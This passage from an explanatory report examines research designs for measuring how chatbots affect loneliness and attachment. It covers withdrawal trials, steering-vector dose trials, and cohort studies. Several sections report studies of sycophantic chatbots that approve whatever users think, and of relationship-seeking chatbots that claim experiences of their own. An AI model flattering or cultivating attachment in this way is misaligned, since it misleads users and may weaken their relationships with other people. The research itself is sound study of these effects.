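For an effect of 0.3 SD, this is 2 × 7.84 / 0.09, or about 175 people per group. For an effect a third as large, 0.1 SD, it is 2 × 7.84 / 0.01, or about 1,570 per group, which is nine times as many.

Given a trial's size, the formula also shows the smallest effect the trial had an 80% chance of detecting if the researchers simply compared the groups at the end.

| Trial | Comparison | People per group | Smallest effect it would probably detect |
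|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games, 3 weeks | 78 and 77 | 0.45 SD |
| Li and colleagues | Sam or a journal, 2 weeks | About 99 | 0.40 SD |
| Rosie | Rosie or a book club, 1 year | About 200 at the start | 0.28 SD |
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days or 1 day without AI | 263 and 237 at the end | 0.25 SD |
| De Freitas and colleagues | A chatbot or a daily survey, 1 week | 314 and 362 | 0.22 SD |

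None of these trials was large enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.1 SD in this way. Guingrich and Graziano found no significant effect on loneliness, which makes a large effect unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. With groups of that size, even an estimate of zero would have a confidence interval extending about 0.31 SD on either side. The trial therefore doesn't show that companion chatbots are harmless, and it doesn't contradict the withdrawal trial.

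A small trial that does find an effect is likely to overstate it. Suppose a chatbot makes people 0.1 SD lonelier and many teams each test it on 78 people per group. About one team in ten will get a significant result, but to be significant, its estimate has to be at least 0.31 SD, three times the true effect. About 5% of the significant results will wrongly suggest that the chatbot makes people less lonely. If journals and newspapers prefer significant results, readers will mostly see these exaggerated estimates.

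Zhao and colleagues could detect an effect of 0.10 SD because they measured loneliness before the trial and several times during it, which made their estimate more precise than the table suggests. Their p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD. An estimate had to be about 0.09 SD or more to be significant, so if the true effect is only 0.05 SD, any significant estimate from this trial would have exaggerated it. The effect is probably in the direction they report, but anyone planning a follow-up should expect a smaller one.

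Measuring loneliness beforehand can roughly halve the number of people a trial needs. If *r* is the correlation between people's scores before and after, adjusting for the earlier score multiplies the number needed by 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.7, a trial looking for an effect of 0.1 SD needs about 800 people per group instead of 1,570.

Small trials are also more useful if researchers can combine them. Ten trials with 160 people per group would together be large enough to detect a difference of 0.1 SD, if they tested similar chatbots and measured similar things. Now, one team measures loneliness with 20 questions and another with three, and the comparison group may play Wordle, keep a journal or attend a book club.

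### Why stopping may not undo starting

Bak-Coleman and colleagues use the language app Duolingo to explain how a withdrawal trial can mislead. Suppose researchers test whether Duolingo teaches people languages by asking a random group of long-time users to stop for a week. At the end of the week, those users would speak Spanish about as well as before, but that wouldn't show that Duolingo had taught them nothing.

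This is an example of hysteresis, in which the state of something depends on its history, so removing a cause does not necessarily reverse its effect. A short break generally understates the effect of anything that people pick up faster than they lose it.

Friendships may work like this. If a woman has spent two years asking ChatGPT for the advice she used to get from her sister, and her sister has gradually stopped calling, two weeks without ChatGPT may get her to call her sister once or twice, but it won't restore the old habit on both sides. If many users are in this position, 0.10 SD is too low an estimate of how years of AI use have affected them.

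A withdrawal trial can also err in the other direction. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that smokers who quit for two weeks often become irritable and gain weight. A two-week trial would therefore make smoking look beneficial, because the benefits of quitting take much longer to appear. Similarly, someone who loses a Replika companion may grieve for it, and in a short trial that grief would look like evidence that Replika had been good for them. This makes withdrawal trials of companion chatbots harder to interpret than trials of assistants, which most people can give up fairly calmly.

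Zhao and colleagues found a hint that part of the effect of AI use is reversible. Loneliness fell more among abstainers who had been using ChatGPT for longer, though not more among those who used it for more minutes a day. Perhaps people who had relied on ChatGPT for years had stopped asking colleagues for help, and quickly started again when they stopped using it. But early adopters differ from later ones in many ways, so length of use may not be the reason.

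The right design depends on the decision the trial will inform. A company about to add an affectionate voice needs a starting trial, because it wants to know how the voice will affect people who don't have it yet. A doctor considering whether to suggest a fortnight without AI needs a withdrawal trial. Hysteresis doesn't matter for that decision, because the doctor wants to know what stopping does now.

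A long enough trial could answer both questions. A company could give a random half of its users the new voice and, six months later, take it away from a random half of that group. Suppose the voice had made people 0.10 SD lonelier, and removing it lowered loneliness by only 0.03 SD over the next two months. Most of the harm would then have remained after the voice was removed, which would be a strong reason to test such features before release rather than rely on recalling them later.

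### Fewer people left to start

Zhao and colleagues think researchers may increasingly have to rely on withdrawal trials as non-users become scarcer. The people who still don't use AI are also becoming less typical. Someone who has avoided ChatGPT until now may dislike it on principle, have little use for a computer, or live with people who can answer their questions. Even a properly randomized trial of such people could give the wrong answer for everyone else.

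Researchers can recruit people who already use AI and give half of them an additional chatbot, but then the comparison group also uses AI. ChatGPT was available to the mothers in the book club throughout the Rosie trial, so the trial measured what Rosie added to whatever else the mothers were using.

This kind of overlap greatly increases the number of people a trial needs. Suppose a chatbot makes its users 0.1 SD lonelier, everyone in one group uses it, and half of the comparison group uses something similar with the same effect. The comparison group will then be 0.05 SD lonelier on average, so the measured difference falls to 0.05 SD. By the formula, the trial needs about 6,270 people per group instead of 1,570. If 80% of the comparison group uses something similar, the trial needs about 39,200 per group.

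Companion chatbots should be easier to study for a while, because many people who use ChatGPT for work have never tried one. But researchers should still record which other AI tools participants use and what they use them for. People who already tell ChatGPT about their day may notice little difference when a trial gives them Replika, and a finding of no effect would then partly reflect their existing use of ChatGPT.

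## Trials that vary the chatbot or the conversation

A company about to release a warmer chatbot needs to know how it will affect people compared with the version they would otherwise have, rather than with no chatbot. Researchers can test this by giving every participant a chatbot and randomly assigning the version or the subject of conversation. This design comes closer than any other to testing the company's actual decision before release. It also doesn't require non-users, who are scarce, and because participants needn't know which version they have, they can't easily report what they think the researchers want to hear.

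Researchers have tested voices, friendliness and flattery in this way, in trials lasting three or four weeks.

### Voice, topic and two versions of one result

The 981 people who finished the trial by Fang and colleagues used ChatGPT for 28 days in one of nine conditions. Each condition combined a way of interacting (text, a voice with a neutral manner or a more engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, impersonal or on any topic). OpenAI's examples of the daily prompts include a personal request for help reflecting on what the participant is most grateful for and an impersonal question about whether remote work makes companies more productive.

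The abstract of the paper's first version, from March 2025, reported that people who used voice seemed at first to be less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but that this advantage shrank at high levels of use. It also reported that personal topics slightly increased loneliness and that impersonal topics were associated with more dependence among heavy users. The abstract of the October 2025 revision reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. It still reports a link between heavier voluntary use and worse outcomes.

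The March results came from statistical models that adjusted for how long each person talked per day. But the assigned condition affected how long people talked, and adjusting for something the treatment changes can make an effect appear where none exists. Suppose contented people type to a chatbot for 5 minutes a day and lonely people for 10, and that voice adds 5 minutes for everyone without affecting anyone's loneliness. Among people who use the chatbot for 10 minutes a day, the typists are lonely and the voice users are contented. A researcher who compared people with equal use would wrongly conclude that voice protects against loneliness. Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text would correctly show no difference.

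OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had announced the trial as preregistered, but registration alone didn't settle which result would lead the abstract. A registration constrains researchers only if it specifies the exact comparison, the variables they will adjust for and which result will be the main one. A company that wants to base a release decision on a trial also needs to write down in advance which result would stop the release. A product manager could have read the March abstract as a reason to offer voice with a daily time limit, and the October abstract as no reason to do anything about voice.

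*The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) still used the earlier reading in July 2026, after the revision. It cited the trial as having found that voice and conversation type influenced emotional dependence.

The revised result doesn't show that voice is harmless either. With only about 327 people per mode, the trial could easily have missed an effect of 0.1 SD.

### Setting the dose of friendliness

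In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues varied how much a chatbot behaves as if it wants a relationship with the user. By their definition, a relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses emotions, claims experiences of its own, gradually tells the user more about itself and shows an interest in the user's life. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body.

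A developer would normally produce such behaviour with a written instruction, but instructions are a crude way to set a dose. "Be fairly warm" means different things to different models, and a user can undo it by asking the chatbot to act more like a tool. Kirk and colleagues instead changed the model's internal calculations. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. The team trained another list of numbers, a steering vector, on about 16,000 examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. Adding the vector makes the first kind of reply more likely, and subtracting it makes the second kind more likely. At one layer of Meta's open model Llama 3.1, the activations *a* become:

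*a*′ = *a* + *λv*

Here *v* is the steering vector and *λ* is the dose. At *λ* = 0 the model behaves as usual, at 1 it is strongly relationship-seeking, and at −1 it is cold and formal. The team used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

The researchers first checked the doses on 297 people, whose ratings of how warm and personal the chatbot seemed rose roughly linearly with *λ*. They also simulated users who asked the chatbot to change its style halfway through a conversation. The steered model's score for relationship-seeking moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while the scores of models following written instructions moved by about 4 points.

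The vector also made the chatbot more sycophantic. When Kirk and colleagues tested it over a slightly wider range than they used in the trial, sycophantic answers rose from 36.9% at the coldest setting to 88.6% at the warmest. So participants with a warmer chatbot probably had a more sycophantic one too, and the trial can't show which trait affected them.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each signed up to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned them to discuss either their emotional and personal lives or UK policy, and to use a chatbot that either did or didn't remember earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one session, 91% stayed to the end, and dropout didn't differ between conditions. In a separate trial, another 1,506 people had a single session, and 86.5% of them answered a follow-up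 survey about a month later.

### Why five doses are better than two

In this trial, the dose-response curve, which shows how an effect changes as the dose rises, went up and then down. People found the chatbot most engaging at *λ* = 0.5. At that dose they were also most attached to it, most likely to see it as a friend and most interested in AI companionship in future. They liked it less at *λ* = 1, perhaps because it claimed too much human experience or displayed too much emotion.

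A trial of two versions could miss an effect that peaks at moderate warmth. Suppose attachment averages 40 points out of 100 with a company's current chatbot, 48 with a moderately warmer one and 41 with a very warm one. If the company tests only the current and very warm versions, it will find a difference of 1 point and may conclude that warmth doesn't matter. It might then release the moderate version as a cautious compromise, even though that version produces the most attachment.

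Kirk and colleagues also had an AI judge score 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 for relationship-seeking. Scores rose over the period, and the median 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as the steered model at *λ* = 0.28, which is a little closer to the peak than to zero. A developer who makes a typical chatbot somewhat friendlier may therefore be moving it towards the dose that produces the most attachment. However, the peak's position is approximate because the trial had about 400 people per dose and tested no doses between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1. Llama 3.1 is also much smaller than the leading commercial models, whose curves may have a different shape.

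### Liking it less and missing it more

Addiction researchers distinguish between liking something and wanting it. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes they no longer enjoy. Kirk and colleagues looked for a mild version of this split. After each conversation, they asked participants how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. Once a week, they also asked how sad participants were that the week's conversations had finished, a feeling they call separation distress.

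In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had gradually fallen and ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions had risen. Separation distress averaged 6 points higher over the month with the relationship-seeking versions, and it also rose faster. The feeling of being understood by the chatbot declined in every group, and fastest with the relationship-seeking versions.

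Most of the rise in separation distress came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. Those who then reported being sad that "my conversations with the AI are finished this week" may have been reacting to the ending as much as to a growing attachment. A trial could separate the two by telling a random half of participants that they could keep the chatbot for another month.

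Kirk and colleagues also used a measure that didn't depend on what people said about their feelings. At the end, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish at once. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, and 44% did it. The rate was highest at the moderately warm dose but also fairly high at the coldest, so the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly on average. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other doses.

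None of this showed up in participants' health. The team measured loneliness, social networks, anxiety, depression and well-being before and after the month, using the UCLA, Lubben, PHQ-4 and WHO-5 questionnaires, and combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. Participants given the warm versions differed from those given the cold ones by 0.00 SD in emotional health (95% confidence interval from 0.05 worse to 0.05 better) and scored 0.04 SD better in social health (from 0.02 worse to 0.10 better). These intervals are narrow enough that the warm versions would more or less have passed if a regulator had set the limit for harm at 0.05 SD. That result would cover only four weeks of short conversations and a comparison with a colder chatbot.

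The topic made a small difference. People who discussed their emotional lives ended the month with emotional health 0.06 SD worse than people who discussed policy. The emotional conversations may not have hurt them, though. They were doing about as well as people who had only a single session, while those who discussed policy were doing better. Arguing about policy with a chatbot may simply be more enjoyable than discussing one's problems with it every weekday. But Kirk and colleagues didn't randomly assign people between the two trials, so the comparison with the single-session group is weaker than the others.

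### What a number needed to harm of 23 means

Averages can hide a minority who react badly, so Kirk and colleagues also sorted individuals by how their answers changed over the month. They associate one pattern, found in 23.0% of people, with dependence. These people liked the chatbot less over time but felt sadder at parting from it. The odds of showing this pattern were 1.28 times as high with a warm version as with a cold one. The team calculated a number needed to harm of 23, meaning that for every 23 people who get a warm version instead of a cold one, one more will show the pattern.

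The conversion depends on how common the pattern is to begin with. If *p* is the share of people who show it, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*). A share of about 21% with the cold versions fits the published figures, which gives:

odds with a cold version = 0.21 / 0.79 = 0.266

odds with a warm version = 1.28 × 0.266 = 0.340

share with a warm version = 0.340 / (1 + 0.340) = 0.254

number needed to harm = 1 / (0.254 − 0.210) ≈ 23

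In a group of 1,000 people, about 254 would show the pattern with a warm chatbot and 210 with a cold one. The same odds ratio of 1.28 would mean a much smaller absolute increase for a rare outcome, so readers need the baseline rate as well as the odds ratio. If only 1% of people showed the pattern with a cold chatbot, about 1.28% would show it with a warm one, and the number needed to harm would be about 360.

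The figure is also much less certain than it looks. Its p-value of 0.025 comes from a one-sided test, which tests only for an increase in dependence. This is defensible when researchers have predicted the direction, but most trials in this field use two-sided tests, which would give a p-value of about 0.05. The corresponding 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1.0 to 1.6, so the number needed to harm could be as low as 11, or there could be no extra cases.

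It is also unclear how much harm the figure represents. Kirk and colleagues classified people by the direction of each trend, not its size, so someone whose liking slips from 80 to 78 while their sadness rises from 5 to 8 counts as showing dependence. They checked the effect of trend size separately, but no threshold on these scales corresponds to a diagnosis. The classification used only liking and sadness at parting, so it doesn't show whether these people were also lonelier or seeing their friends less. Separation distress also jumped in the final week for most people, so 68% of participants had a rising trend in wanting, whatever version they used.

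The painkiller rofecoxib had a number needed to harm of about 63, which looks safer than 23, but each extra case was a heart attack or a stroke. The trial supports the claim that friendly chatbots probably make a pattern worth watching somewhat more common, not that they harm one user in 23. The estimate was stronger for people who had emotional conversations with a warm version, which is closest to how people use a companion chatbot. Compared with people who discussed policy with a cold version, their number needed to harm was 11 (p = 0.002).

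### Flattery and real friends

The warm chatbots in that trial were also sycophantic. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, kept the tone the same and varied only how the chatbot responded to the user's opinions. They ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 Americans in total. A sycophantic version of GPT-4o supported whatever the user thought. GPT-4o tends to approve of people even without being told to, so for the neutral version they ran each reply through the model a second time to remove any approving language.

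The early studies were short. In one, people said that when seeking advice they wanted understanding and reassurance more from those close to them than from an AI. But after one conversation about a problem of their own, they rated the sycophantic version of the chatbot much higher than the neutral one on understanding and reassurance, and no higher on practical information. In another study, people who had just talked to the sycophantic version expected a friend, relative or partner to take a little more effort to understand them (0.18 SD), and felt less need to discuss the problem further (0.26 SD).

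The three-week study had 1,364 participants. Some had 12 sessions with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest used no chatbot for the study. On a seven-point scale, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 on average, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one. The difference is 0.20 SD, equivalent to about one person in five lowering their rating by a point. People with the sycophantic chatbot spent no less time with other people. They also came closer to preferring the chatbot to friends and family for personal advice.

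Ibrahim and colleagues think people come to judge their friends against a chatbot that understands them without effort. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the chatbot, compared with 0.13 points more in the sycophantic group. The explanation is plausible, and a separate study ruled out one alternative explanation, that the sycophantic version leaves users blaming the other people in their disputes. But nobody randomly assigned how understood people felt, so the trial is better evidence that sycophancy has an effect than that this explanation is correct.

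The satisfaction result needs replication because the measure, though preregistered, was exploratory. Of the four primary outcomes, only the shift in where people would go for advice clearly differed between the sycophantic and neutral groups. Sycophancy had no significant effect on how well people felt understood by others or on their intellectual humility, and it didn't make them rate themselves further above the average person. The conversations were also about situations in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. That makes an effect of flattery easier to detect, but flattery would probably have fewer opportunities to influence people in most ordinary chats.

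The sycophantic version may have made people's friendships less satisfying, or the neutral one may have made them more satisfying. The group without a chatbot can't show which happened, because it didn't fill in the weekly surveys that measured satisfaction. Merck faced the same ambiguity with naproxen. A company choosing between the two versions could ignore it, because friendships were more satisfying with the neutral one in either case.

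In the fifth study, 500 people had short conversations with all three versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. A company that released the version users preferred in a quick comparison would have released the sycophantic one.

The effects in the longer study were no larger among people with few friends or high trust in AI. If that holds up, sycophancy is an example of common, mild harm. The researchers didn't need OpenAI's help because they could set up the versions themselves by giving instructions to a commercial model, just as Kirk and colleagues could alter Llama because Meta had published it. In a talk, *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a member of Kirk's research team says the team has studied almost 100,000 people in randomised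 trials, so a public institute can readily run trials of this kind.

### One session or twenty

Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of single replies or short conversations. The trials by Kirk and colleagues show what these ratings miss. The table gives the difference between warm and cold versions, in points out of 100.

| Measure | After one session | After a month of sessions |
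|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot is | 11 | 4 |
| How likely the person is to seek AI companionship in future | 1.3 (not significant) | 5.8 |
| How far the person believes AI is really conscious | 0.9 (not significant) | 4.9 |

The engagement figures come from the same people's first and twentieth sessions. The other two rows compare the month-long trial with the single-session trial, whose participants answered about a month after their one conversation. Someone who tested the warm version for an afternoon would overestimate its appeal and miss almost all of its effect on what people later want or believe.

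The contrast in the lower rows may be somewhat exaggerated. Two effects don't necessarily differ because one trial's result was significant and the other's wasn't, especially when the smaller trial's estimate is less precise. Still, other findings support the contrast. People were about twice as likely to say goodbye to the chatbot after a month as after a single session. The gap in self-disclosure between people assigned to emotional topics and those assigned to policy more than doubled from the first week to the fourth.

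Some effects appeared much sooner. By the end of the first week, people had decided whether the chatbot was more of a tool or a friend, and their views then stayed much the same. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, the shift towards asking the chatbot for advice also emerged early and persisted. A one-week trial could detect some changes in attitude before a release. A company short of time would do better with a week of repeated conversations than with a much larger number of single ones. But a week-long trial would still have missed most of the rise in separation distress, and it might have measured people when the novelty was strongest.

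### Whether attachment now predicts harm later

All three trials ended within a month, but the harms people worry about most, such as losing friends, may take a year or more to appear. Measuring attachment before release is useful only if attachment works as a surrogate outcome for those later harms, as blood pressure does for strokes.

There is little evidence for using attachment as a surrogate. Participants who felt sadder at parting from the chatbot were more interested in future AI companionship, but both of these are attitudes. Year-long studies have had mixed results, and they examine how much people use chatbots rather than how attached they were after the first month. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* found that more use predicted more loneliness on a single question, but it found no significant effect on a broader measure of social connection.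 *Living with AI Companions* lost most of its participants before the second survey.

One can also argue that attachment is harmless. People are sad when a good television series ends, and few people would consider that a symptom. Kirk and colleagues point out that in human relationships, early excitement usually fades while attachment grows. They find the pattern in their trial more worrying because the feeling of being understood also declined. But the warm versions raised attachment without measurably increasing average loneliness or depression. Either the harm takes longer to develop or this amount of attachment does none, and a four-week trial can't establish which.

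Researchers could start to find out by following the participants of such a trial for a year. They would check whether people who were more attached at four weeks became lonelier by month twelve than people who were equally lonely at four weeks but less attached. If not, attachment would be a poor warning sign for individuals.

Even if attachment did predict loneliness, reducing attachment might not reduce loneliness, just as yellow fingers predict lung cancer but washing them doesn't prevent it. Attachment might be a sign that someone's social life was already getting worse, in which case a chatbot designed to produce less attachment would leave them just as lonely. Researchers would need several randomised trials of different features to learn whether changes to a chatbot that raise attachment also raise loneliness later.

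Suppose ten year-long trials each tested a feature, and found that features that raised separation distress by 6 points after four weeks raised loneliness by about 0.05 SD after a year, while those that raised it by 12 points raised loneliness by about 0.10 SD. A company could then use four-week results to predict a new feature's effect on loneliness. A voice that raised separation distress by 9 points in four weeks would probably raise loneliness by about 0.075 SD after a year, and the company could decide whether to accept that. If the trials showed no such pattern, a four-week attachment score would not help the company decide whether to release a feature, even if attached people tended to be lonelier.

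Running ten trials of a year each would be expensive, and participants would have to keep the same version of the chatbot throughout while everyone else's was updated. Most of the versions tested would be out of date by the end, but the trials would be worth running because the relationship between early attachment and later loneliness might still hold for newer ones. Researchers would also want to measure other early markers, such as satisfaction with friends, which is closer to the outcome that matters than sadness at parting from a chatbot is.

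Until someone has done this, a rise in attachment after four weeks is a good reason to keep a trial running and delay giving the feature to everyone, but a four-week attachment score isn't enough to show whether the feature is harmful or safe. A marker that worked well for typed conversations might fail for voice chatbots or agents, so researchers would have to keep checking it against long trials of new kinds of product.

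## Cohort studies that follow users over time

The trials that compared versions of a chatbot lasted a month at most. A cohort study can follow people for years while they use chatbots however they like. It can also include people a trial would exclude or fail to attract, such as someone who couldn't bear to give up a chatbot for two weeks. Elizabeth Dunn, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, considers the effect of chatbots on severely lonely people an urgent and unanswered question, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

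The drawback is the familiar one that lonely people may be more likely to choose a chatbot.

### Surveys that ask only once

Many studies of companion chatbots don't follow users over time. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. People who used it mainly for companionship scored about half a point lower on a seven-point well-being scale than people who used it just as intensively for other purposes. Overall, though, more intensive use was associated with higher well-being.

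People with few close friends and relatives were more likely to use Character.AI for companionship, so low well-being may have come before the chatbot use, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Stanford (2026) nevertheless reported that opening up to chatbots "made some people feel not better but worse", which a single survey can't show.

Other surveys have found mixed results. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, people in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a survey of 20,847 people, daily AI users aged 45 to 64 had 50% higher odds of at least moderate depression. Chatbots may affect these groups differently, or the kinds of people who choose to use them may differ between the groups.

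### A year in four countries

For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Dunn surveyed adults in the UK, the United States, Canada and Australia every four months for a year. Hedrih's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026) reports that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. In each survey, 26% to 30% of respondents said they had used a chatbot socially in the past four months. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company.

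Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and that people who used chatbots more also tended to feel more isolated after the same interval. They measured isolation with a single question. With a broader measure of social connection, they again found that less connected people later used chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict a loss of connection.

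Dunn's explanation is that feelings of isolation change fairly easily, while a person's sense of being connected to others is more stable. This is plausible, and it would mean that a study using only a broad scale might take years to detect harm. But a single question is less reliable than a full scale, and researchers who try two measures have two chances of a significant result. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

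### Working out which came first

The usual tool for this kind of data is a cross-lagged panel model. It predicts people's loneliness in one survey from both their loneliness and their chatbot use in the survey before:

*L*ₜ₊₁ = *a* + *b* × *L*ₜ + *c* × *C*ₜ + error

Here *L* is loneliness, *C* is chatbot use and *t* is the number of the survey. The coefficient *b* shows how much loneliness persists, and *c* shows whether chatbot use predicts later loneliness among people who started out equally lonely. If both measures are in standard deviations (SD) and *c* is 0.05, a person whose chatbot use was one SD higher than that of someone equally lonely in April would on average be 0.05 SD lonelier in August. Researchers also estimate the equation with *L* and *C* swapped to see whether loneliness predicts later chatbot use.

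The trouble is that two people who give the same answer in April may not be equally lonely in general. One of them may be a lonely person who was having a good week. Suppose some people are always lonelier than others and always use chatbots more, but chatbots don't affect anyone's loneliness. If loneliness scores correlate at 0.6 from one survey to the next, and chatbot use correlates at 0.3 with loneliness in either survey, the model gives:

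*c* = (0.3 − 0.6 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.3²) = 0.12 / 0.91 ≈ 0.13

A researcher would conclude that heavier use increases loneliness, although in this example it has no effect. The false effect is also larger than the 0.10 SD that Zhao and colleagues found in their withdrawal trial.

A newer version of the model, the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, deals with this by separating differences between people from changes within a person. It estimates each person's usual level of loneliness and of chatbot use, then tests whether people who use a chatbot more than *they* usually do become lonelier than *they* usually are.

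This version needs at least three surveys, and it can still fail. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times, but the within-person model did not converge, meaning the software could not find a stable solution. The study instead used a model that mixes differences between students with changes within each student. In that model, students who felt supported by chatbots were later less lonely, but also more anxious about socialising, which predicted more loneliness. Folk and Dunn used four surveys and describe increases in chatbot use that came before increases in isolation.

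Even a within-person model removes only influences that stay constant. Suppose a man's closest friend moves abroad in May. He talks to a chatbot more than usual in June, and by October he is lonelier than usual because he has nobody to go out with. In the model, June's conversations will appear to have caused October's loneliness. Folk and Dunn tried to address this by asking about major events such as a breakup, a house move or a new baby. Breakups tended to precede a loss of social connection but not a rise in chatbot use, so they probably don't explain the results. A friendship that fades over several months is harder to capture because few people would report it as an event.

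Folk and Dunn's study is therefore good evidence that loneliness leads people to use chatbots, since both of their measures agree and the idea is unsurprising. The suspicion that chatbots then make people lonelier is reasonable, and the withdrawal trial somewhat strengthens it.

### Character.AI users a year later

*Living with AI Companions*, from the Stanford-led team that ran the Character.AI survey, surveyed 1,182 people and received follow-up responses from 439 of them about a year later. Of those 439, 108 had stopped using chatbots.

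Among the 331 who continued, the number who described their chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who had used Character.AI intensively at the start were more likely to use it for companionship a year later, even after the team adjusted for their original purpose. A four-week trial could easily miss this change. The results also suggest that a company can't identify everyone at risk by asking new users why they signed up.

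The results on well-being are weaker than they first appear. Intensive use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year later. But in the second survey, people whose current use was one SD more intensive scored 0.08 SD lower on well-being, after adjustment for their score a year earlier. Because that survey measured use and well-being at the same time, low well-being could have led to intensive use as easily as the reverse.

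The team's explanation is that time with chatbots displaces time with people. Heavier users did spend less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. But the researchers asked about time with others only in the second survey, so they couldn't tell whether it had fallen since the first. Someone whose friends had moved away during the year would fit the pattern just as well.

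The team also repeated the analysis assuming that use between the surveys was a mix of the amounts people reported at the start and at the end. The link with lower well-being remained, but it weakened as the team gave more weight to use at the start. If heavy use took months to do harm, one might expect earlier use to matter more. The researchers had no record of how Character.AI changed its models or moderation during the study, so they couldn't check whether users were responding to a different product.

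### When 63% of people don't come back

Only 37% of the original participants answered the second survey. People who used chatbots more intensively were less likely to return, and so were people with higher well-being, although the usual worry is that the unhappiest people drop out. Average agreement with "I am satisfied with my life" was 4.99 out of 7 among everyone in the first survey and 4.41 among those who answered the second. At least some of that difference arises because less contented people were more likely to return.

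The team recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and most of the loss came from participants leaving the site. A year later, 59.5% of the original participants were no longer active there. Of the roughly 478 people left to contact, 92% answered. Leaving Prolific could be related to loneliness, though. People may stop doing paid surveys because they have found a job or a partner, or because they have become too depressed to continue.

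To correct for dropout, the researchers used a method named after the economist James Heckman. They first estimated each person's chance of returning from what they knew at the start, such as age, well-being, chatbot use and the number of tasks the person had completed on Prolific. They then converted that chance into a number called the inverse Mills ratio:

*λ* = *φ*(*z*) / *Φ*(*z*)

*Φ*(*z*) is the person's estimated chance of returning, which is also the area under a standard bell curve to the left of *z*, and *φ*(*z*) is the height of the curve at *z*. Someone with an 80% chance of returning gets a *λ* of 0.35, and someone with a 10% chance gets 1.75.

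A person who returned despite having only a 10% chance of doing so probably had some reason that the researchers didn't measure, such as a lot of free time. If people like that also tend to be unusually unhappy, well-being will vary with *λ*. Adding *λ* to the equation for well-being lets the model adjust for this.

The correction assumes that the unmeasured influences on returning and on well-being follow a bell curve, and that something affects whether people return but has no separate connection with the outcome. The obvious candidate is the number of tasks completed on Prolific, which was the strongest predictor of returning. But people who do many paid surveys may be short of money or spend a lot of time at home. In the equations for time spent with others, *λ* made a clear difference, as it would if frequent survey-takers saw fewer people. It made almost no difference in the equations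 for well-being, which is reassuring only if the assumptions hold.

The overall link between use and well-being depends heavily on the people who didn't return. Among all 1,182 people, it is approximately the average of the links among those who returned and those who didn't, weighted by their numbers. The 37% who returned contribute 0.37 × −0.08, or about −0.03, so a link of just 0.05 in the opposite direction among the rest would cancel that out. If 80% had returned, it would take an opposite link of 0.32, which is hard to believe. At 37%, the correction is worth making, but it can't replace the missing answers, and the result is best treated as a description of the people who came back.

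### Starting at first use

Researchers can count the people who drop out during a study, but a study of existing users misses the many who quit before it began. The Character.AI cohort included only people who had used the platform for more than a month and talked to at least three chatbots, and about half had used it for more than a year. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) analysed a survey of 467 people who had created their AI companions an average of 19 months earlier. Both samples left out anyone who had already tried a companion, felt worse and deleted it.

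Drug researchers have the same difficulty with people who are already taking a medicine, because those it made ill have often stopped. Suppose 1,000 people start using a new companion chatbot in January and it soon makes 200 of them lonelier. By July, three quarters of those 200 have given it up, compared with a quarter of the others:

| | Started in January | Stopped by July | Still using it in July |
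|---|---|---|---|
| Lonelier because of the chatbot | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| Not lonelier | 800 | 200 | 600 |
| Share who are lonelier | 20% | 43% | 8% |

The chatbot made 20% of the people who tried it lonelier, but only 8% of the people still using it in July. Researchers who recruit users then may miss even this effect, because the 50 people in that 8% were already lonelier at the first measurement. If nothing more changes, a study that runs from July to December will show no increase in loneliness.

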